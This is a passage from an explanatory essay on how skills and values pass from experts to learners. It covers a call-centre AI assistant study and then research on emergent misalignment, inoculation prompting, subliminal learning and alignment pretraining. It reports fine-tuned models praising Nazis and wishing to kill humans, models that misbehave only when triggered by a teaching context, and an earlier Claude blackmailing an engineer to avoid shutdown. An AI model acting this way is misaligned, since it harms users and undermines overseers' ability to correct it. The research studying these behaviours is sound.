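Agents got the assistant at different times because they first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people taught it. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. In the average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had it with others who did not have it yet, as Ash and colleagues did with judges. Managers may have favoured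 better agents, since those who eventually got the assistant had already been solving more problems than those who never got it. But the results were similar for 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

Before they had the assistant, agents solved about two problems an hour. The assistant raised that rate by 15 per cent on average and by 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth, but made no clear difference for the most skilled fifth. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

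### When the assistant broke down

Novices may have improved only because they had good replies to paste. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this because the assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, leaving agents without suggestions. During these outages, agents who had used it for a month were hardly faster than they had been before they got it, but after three months they were faster.

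This improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But the agents who followed suggestions may have been quicker learners anyway. Outages were also rare, and customers may have had different problems during them. The evidence that some learning lasted is encouraging but not conclusive.

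Novices also came to write more like experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a program to score how similar agents' chats were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When the program compared high-skilled agents' chats with low-skilled agents' chats, the average score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. An agent's own chats, compared from one month to the next, scored only 0.67, so the gap closed by about half. The less skilled agents changed their writing more than the top performers did.

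Some of this similarity probably came from agents using the same suggestions, and changes in customers' questions could also have affected it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only how long chats lasted during the outages, so we don't know whether novices kept the experts' manner when they had to write every word themselves.

### Whose idea of a good agent?

The baker's apprentice in a town with several bakers can choose whom to copy, but at the software company the employer chose for everybody by telling the developers which agents it considered top performers. It judged agents by how quickly they finished a chat, how many problems they solved and whether customers said they would recommend them.

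These measures are sensible, but others are possible. One agent might fix a shopkeeper's payroll in 25 minutes, but he comes back with the same problem every month. Another might take 70 minutes to teach him to do it himself, and he never needs to ask again. The first agent gets through more chats and may well look better on the company's measures. If the company uses her chats as the model for everyone, new agents will learn her tact and good questions, but also her habit of not explaining.

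Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated agents' skill by averaging their ranks on the same three measures. They found that novices came to write like experts, that is, like people who score well on the company's measures. This is good evidence that the assistant passed on a standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard was good.

The study's measure of fluent English also depends on a choice of standard, because it estimates how likely it is that a native speaker of American English wrote the text. "I could care less" passes, although it is ungrammatical. Filipino agents often wish customers "a blessed day", which is grammatical but lowers their scores because few Americans say it. The assistant raised these scores, most of all in the Philippines. American customers may find the higher-scoring text easier to read, but an agent can raise the score by dropping that phrase without getting any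 better at fixing payroll problems.

It is much less clear that agents took on the company's purposes. After the assistant arrived, customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. But an agent can write that she is happy to help without being happy, and she had a financial reason to work faster. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could answer the same number of questions with 12 per cent fewer hours of work, so a novice who wanted only her bonus could still help her employer to cut costs. The managers also warned that companies often raise the targets when too many people meet them, in which case she might lose the bonus.

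### Biologists with cameras on their heads

Written instructions leave out as much in biology as they did for the physicists who tried to build lasers from journal articles. The New York Times (2026) describes how Transfyr, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tries to record what such instructions omit. Scientists in its laboratory wear small cameras on headbands and quietly describe their work into microphones, while three more cameras film each bench from above. The company also keeps readings from the equipment and the lot numbers of boxes of gloves, in case fumes from a glove affect an experiment. AI models identify the objects and actions in the video and describe what happens every few seconds.

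Charlie Low, a technician who visited Transfyr, is known for her "magic hands", scientists' term for people whose experiments keep working. While extracting RNA from cells, she let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. She hadn't noticed, and the extra time improved the experiment.

Low's timing is a clear case of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge. An apprentice who imitated her closely might have learned it, while a supervisor who held her to the protocol would have corrected it and made her results worse.

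Recording everything makes it possible to find such details, but does not show which of them matter. If software compares 1,000 details of successful and failed experiments, and none of them makes any difference, about 50 will still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Somebody then has to repeat the experiment with and without each promising detail. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication who is not involved with Transfyr, likes the idea of recording everything first and working out later what matters. But he wants the company to prove that its method improves science, for example by tracking half the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with the other half.

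Scientists can also use tacit skill as an excuse for a result that nobody else can repeat. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that people reason better for a short time after listening to Mozart. When other researchers could not find the effect, Rauscher replied that they weren't good enough at running the experiment. After years of work, scientists found little evidence of the effect. Recordings might have shortened the argument, but only if both sides had agreed on what a well-run experiment looked like.

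Collins has a similar doubt about Transfyr. He is optimistic about its work in molecular biology, where scientists have settled many of the basic questions. He doubts that recordings would help as much in less settled fields, where researchers still argue over what a useful experiment would be. Biologists can presumably agree on whether an RNA extraction has gone well, and so on which experts to film. In a divided field, the company would have to choose one side's experts. People might then learn from the recordings how to run that side's experiments very well, but not whether the experiments were worth running.

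### Two ways to carve a cracked stone

Even a perfect recording of an expert's actions leaves out her reasons for them. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that a model of an expert should therefore include how she interprets a situation and what she values. In Yuan's account, an expert has several commitments, such as to tradition and to new ideas, and cannot always satisfy them all. She settles such conflicts again and again until her way of settling them becomes a stable set of values, which then guides what she does. Yuan writes this as

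*T* = *f*(*C*, *I*), *V* = *g*(*T*), *A* = *h*(*V*),

where *C* is the situation, *I* the expert's commitments, *T* the tension between them, *V* her values and *A* her action. The formulas state only what depends on what, since Yuan leaves the three functions open.

Yuan illustrates the idea with two imaginary jade carvers. Both receive an irregular, badly cracked stone with bands of colour. One sees the crack as a natural feature and carves as little as possible, while the other sees it as a defect, removes it and makes the shape regular. Across 12 kinds of stone, the carvers chose different actions at 68 per cent of the steps. This figure depends on how Yuan designed the two characters, and Yuan does not present the example as evidence about real carvers.

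The example does not quite support the claim that behaviour is not enough, because the two carvers behave differently. A machine that copied either of them would copy that difference too, at least for familiar stones. A better example would be two carvers who treat familiar stones alike for different reasons. Yuan says such cases exist but doesn't develop one in detail. Yuan also has no standard procedure yet for identifying an expert's commitments from interviews or recordings. Any procedure that relied on behaviour alone would have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

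Yuan's carvers show why it matters whom a company records. If the company trained a machine on both carvers equally, the machine might cut away the crack as one would and then leave the shape irregular as the other would. Neither carver would call the result good work. To avoid this, someone has to decide which carver to follow, or at least label each recording with the carver's name.

### Who trains the next experts?

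At the software company, the best agents gained little from the assistant. They solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that an AI tool can disrupt the way top support agents work. Yet the best agents in the American study followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, as the others did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents stop thinking of their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from. They suggest paying people for the examples they contribute.

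Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, mathematically models a related danger, that machines may take over the simple tasks through which novices learn. In the model, people are novices first and experts later. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. To produce anything, an expert needs help with *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of them, so the expert hires *N* − *I* novices for the rest. There are as many novices as experts, so only the most skilled 1/(*N* − *I*) of the experts can hire enough novices to produce anything.

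Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. The best 25 experts then train all the novices. If machines take over two of the four jobs, each expert needs only two novices, and 50 experts can work. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at once because more experts are producing and the machines do their share of the tasks better. But half the novices now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th, so the next generation is less skilled than it would have been.

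Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but in the model they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future earnings, because no lender can repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour, so the best experts have less reason to take them on once machines do the same tasks. Ide shows that this can slow growth and even leave present and future generations worse off overall.

Automation can also lead experts to train more novices. If machines save an expert so much time that she can run three projects at once, with two novices on each, she will train six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers have fared worse in the occupations most exposed to it. But this evidence does not yet show where those young people went instead, or whom they learned from.

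In Ide's basic model, novices can learn only by working beside an expert. The call centre is a partial exception, since one good agent's chats could help train thousands of people who never met her. For some skills, recordings may therefore make up for part of what novices lose when they no longer work with the best people, but they are less likely to replace a mentor who looks at a novice's own work. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and others in which young software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

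Ide treats what a novice inherits as a single number, the mentor's skill. If novices also pick up standards and aims from the people they work beside, sending them to different mentors will also change which standards and aims they learn.

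## Language models that take on traits from their training examples

The assistant at the software company picked up the best agents' habit of asking questions first because the habit appeared in their chats. In 2025 researchers reported that language models can also take on traits that appear nowhere in their training examples. For instance, a model trained only to write unsafe computer code may later praise Nazis.

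### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which a user asked a programming assistant for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant did not mention it. When the researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) quotes such a model's reply to a user who offered to grant it a wish. The model replied that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

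Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In this research, an answer is misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control people, or recommends something illegal or unethical. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, about 20 per cent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent, which is the fairer estimate and still surprising for a model whose new examples contained only code.

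The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

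But many models hardly show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill before it did, so a developer who stopped in time would get most of the skill without the misalignment. Further training can also change some of a model's norms with little loss of ability.

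### The same code for a good reason

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of model for comparison. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned to give the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned.

The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the wider change. A baker might underprove a loaf to show his apprentice the fault, or to sell it to a customer who doesn't know better. The apprentice sees the same technique both times, but only the sale suggests that her master is dishonest. Betley and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the models. When a user asks for insecure code, the request is enough to explain why the assistant wrote it, without assuming bad intentions. If this is right, models learn from the apparent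 purpose of an act as well as from the act itself, much as small children infer a rule from an adult's deliberate act.

Giordani looked for this difference in the training process, where each example shifts a model's weights in some direction. Giordani compared the shifts that the two sets of insecure code would cause in an ordinary model. Shifts from the same set were often similar, while shifts from different sets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the code was identical. Giordani subtracted the average shift before comparing them, which can make two sets look opposed when they merely differ. Still, the comparison suggests that what a model learns from a piece of code depends on what the user asked for.

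More recent work suggests that giving a model a good reason for writing insecure code may hide the wider misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had asked for. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the same questions appeared inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including one that said women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost none either way, and the figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned partly when to behave badly. An apprentice who understood why her master had underproved the loaf would not start cheating customers whenever somebody mentioned teaching.

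*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, for example to a request for advice, could greatly change how much misalignment appeared, even when the content stayed the same. The users who gave a good reason for wanting insecure code also worded their requests differently, so some of the contrast may come from the wording rather than the purpose.

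### What sort of person would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it learns to predict what all kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training makes it write as one character, the assistant. On this view, each new example is evidence about that character, and training on it makes the assistant more like someone who would have written it.

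Suppose the odds are initially 999 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a flaw in one task out of ten, and a malicious one in nine out of ten. Each flawed piece of code then multiplies the odds of malice by nine. After four, the odds of malice are 6,561 to 999, a probability of 87 per cent. But if users ask for flawed code, both programmers will supply it equally often, so even 6,000 examples do not change the odds. Training may have a similar effect, although models do not do this calculation explicitly.

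Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. The theory also covers this stranger case, because someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country at one point had 38 states.

Wang and colleagues found signs of such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a program that separates the model's internal activity into many patterns. One of these, which they call the toxic persona, was most active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every model misaligned by training on bad code or advice. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. These results suggest more strongly than a correlation would that the pattern contributes to misalignment.

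Giordani instead proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens a model's earlier training in good conduct. A model trained on insecure code assigned the answer about killing humans roughly the same probability as a version that had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. The two accounts overlap, since a model that loses its trained character has to fall back on others. But Wang and colleagues produced the same broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training cannot be the whole explanation.

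In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a harder case. They trained a model to express nothing worse than odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model detects malice even in these answers. The result would also make sense if the model had taken on a sarcastic or contrary character, but it is easy to think of a character that fits once the result is known. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of models' behaviour their theory explains.

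### Asking for the fault in advance

If the stated reason for an act affects what a model learns, developers can change that reason on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally pick up both habits, but when every example included an instruction to speak Spanish, it later answered in English, though still often in capitals. They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that adding this instruction cut misaligned answers from about 20 to about 3 per cent in a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

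The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but didn't mention errors did not help. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model to answer in Spanish whenever its instructions said it was Bob. During later training, telling the model it was Bob reduced how much Spanish it picked up, even though the instruction didn't mention Spanish.

Some researchers think inoculation works by making the examples less surprising. For each word in an example, training raises the model's score for that word in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it. If an instruction raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the increase in the score is one-ninth as large, so the model changes much less. This explanation doesn't involve blame or intention, but it is compatible with the explanation based on purposes, because a good reason for an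 act also makes the act less surprising.

Even so, models respond to instructions less sensibly than a person would respond to reasons. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on examples that might teach it to agree with users' mistakes. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct prevented much of this, but the instruction worked far less well when "behave" was replaced with "respond".

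An instruction used in training to suppress a trait can also trigger it later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked their name without that instruction, these models almost never answered "Hitler", while models trained without it did so 31 per cent of the time. When the instruction was included, the models trained with it answered "Hitler" nearly every time, and many also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method, where reversing the instruction's meaning often still brought out the bad behaviour.

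### Owls in a list of numbers

In all of these experiments, a reader could see something odd in the training examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through examples in which nobody can see it.

Researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, but without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal did not change in this way.

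Misalignment passed between models too. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that had been trained on insecure code, after removing 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. When the student instead learned from the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, with wrong answers and any sign of misalignment filtered out, the figure was about 8 per cent. Numbers from a teacher trained on insecure code that users had asked for did not have this effect.

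Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It generally requires the teacher and the student to come from the same base model, the model before either received its special training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did pass preferences to each other. When the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preference did not change. In *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the work, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) add that they looked through many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

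They also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject, its weights cannot move against the teacher's change, and except in rare cases they move at least partly the same way, so the student also gets slightly better at the teacher's goal.

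A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a student can acquire a teacher's trait by learning to match its numbers. Teacher and student both start with the two weights at 0. A model's liking for owls is measured by *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 1, so its number also rises from 0 to 1. The student is then trained only to match that number, with no examples about owls. This training changes both weights equally, because each affects the number equally, and it stops when *a* and *b* are both 0.5. The student has acquired half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were built differently, so that its number was *b* − *a*, the same training would raise *b* to 0.5 and lower *a* to −0.5, and the student would like owls less than it did before training.

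The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes many, so it does not predict how strong the effect will be. In open models, the effect did not appear for some animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. That would not easily explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a tiny program for recognising handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a study of the open models Gemma and Llama, reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student roughly doubled the transfer, which suggests that the transfer depends on details of the weights rather than on any meaning in the numbers.

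This is very different from apprenticeship. A baker's apprentice learns what the baker cares about from what he does and says, and anyone else who worked beside him could learn it too. She could not learn that he loves rye from a list of his telephone numbers. The student model does pick up a trait from numbers, because it began with the same weights as the teacher model, not because the two shared any work. A different kind of model could not pick up the trait from those numbers.

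### What people write about machines

If models learn characters from text, what people write about AI may affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training fairly small models from scratch. They filtered most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, out of one model's training text. For other models, they left the text unchanged or added documents about AI systems behaving badly or well in difficult situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, such as deciding whether a successor should serve its developers or itself.

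| Training text | Bad action chosen, situations used for the added documents | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the bad action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent may only mean that the models had no strong tendency either way. The fall to 9 per cent is much more convincing, especially since the model did as well in situations that the added documents had not covered. After all the models had received the same further training as assistants, plus an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good stories still chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered one. The added documents lowered scores on tests of general ability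 by at most 4 percentage points. However, the model with extra bad stories also behaved better than the unfiltered one after the assistant training, so adding bad stories does not always lead to worse behaviour.

Language models wrote all the added documents. Only the comparison with the filtered text gives direct evidence about text written by people, and it shows a smaller effect.

Anthropic suspects that science fiction influenced its model, Claude. In tests with invented scenarios, an earlier version sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model took such a scenario for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a fictional AI would. Consistent with this explanation, it behaved worse in a similar scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, when the AI had a name other than Claude.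 Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on new stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not specifically about blackmail.

### Reasons as well as examples

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce a model's bad behaviour by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up a chance to do something unethical. Its average rate of bad behaviour on three tests, for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant still behaved well but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

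Another set of training examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked as well with about 1/28 as much text. In the test scenarios, the AI itself faced the dilemma, so the model could hardly have copied its answers from similar cases. It also did better on a broader check of its behaviour than models trained on examples close to the tests.

The replies may have differed in more than their reasons, because Claude rewrote each draft of the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. When the researchers skipped this step, the replies still gave advice about a dilemma, but the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent. The quality of the reasoning apparently matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models do best with both demonstrations and principles.

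Explanations can also settle what demonstrations leave open. Someone who watches a man walk round a rug cannot tell whether he wants to spare the rug or enjoy the view unless he explains. Anthropic researchers trained models on documents that attributed the same cheese preferences to different values, then fine-tuned them all on identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the values from its own documents to other subjects, such as books, transport and art. Models trained on the documents but not the examples did so less well.

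An apprentice could be in the same position. If her master buys flour from a nearby mill, she may believe that he does it to save money or to support his neighbours. Either belief will lead her to buy the same flour until the mill raises its prices. The cheese experiment suggests that telling her his reason beforehand could affect what she does then, though people may not adopt a stated reason as readily as these models did.

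### Who wrote the examples?

Most of these experiments used examples written by models, so their results may apply less to learning from people than they seem to. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that, as far as they know, nobody has yet produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on human writing. All the known cases used model-written examples or rewards.

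Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated patterns linked to misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. They turned these pages into answers to made-up questions, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Models trained on these answers often produced nonsense but gave misaligned answers less than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also had a language model write new questions and answers, using the same pages only as inspiration. Models trained on this material gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 per cent of the time and produced much less nonsense. Material inspired by random pages had a smaller effect, so the subject mattered too. The model-written material may have had more effect than the original wording because of its neat question-and-answer form or because of something in the way models write,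 and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on 6,000 flawed pieces of code that people had written for real projects. As long as the models still wrote coherently, they gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time, and the toxic persona was not very active. But most of the programmers had presumably made honest mistakes, while the model-written flaws were deliberate. If models respond to apparent purpose, that alone might explain the difference.

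Models pick up narrower traits from people. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds, choosing replies that were both persuasive and abusive. During training, they tried several instructions that asked for a rude reply. Most of these made the model less abusive afterwards without making it less persuasive. The model had therefore learned an abusive manner from human writing that developers could partly separate from the skill of persuasion. They did not test whether the model's conduct changed on unrelated subjects.

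Human demonstrators also share no weights with a model, so the theorem about subliminal learning does not apply to them. It could apply if a company had a language model tidy up its best human agents' chats and then trained another copy of that model on the result. The copy might then learn some trait of the first model along with the agents' tact.
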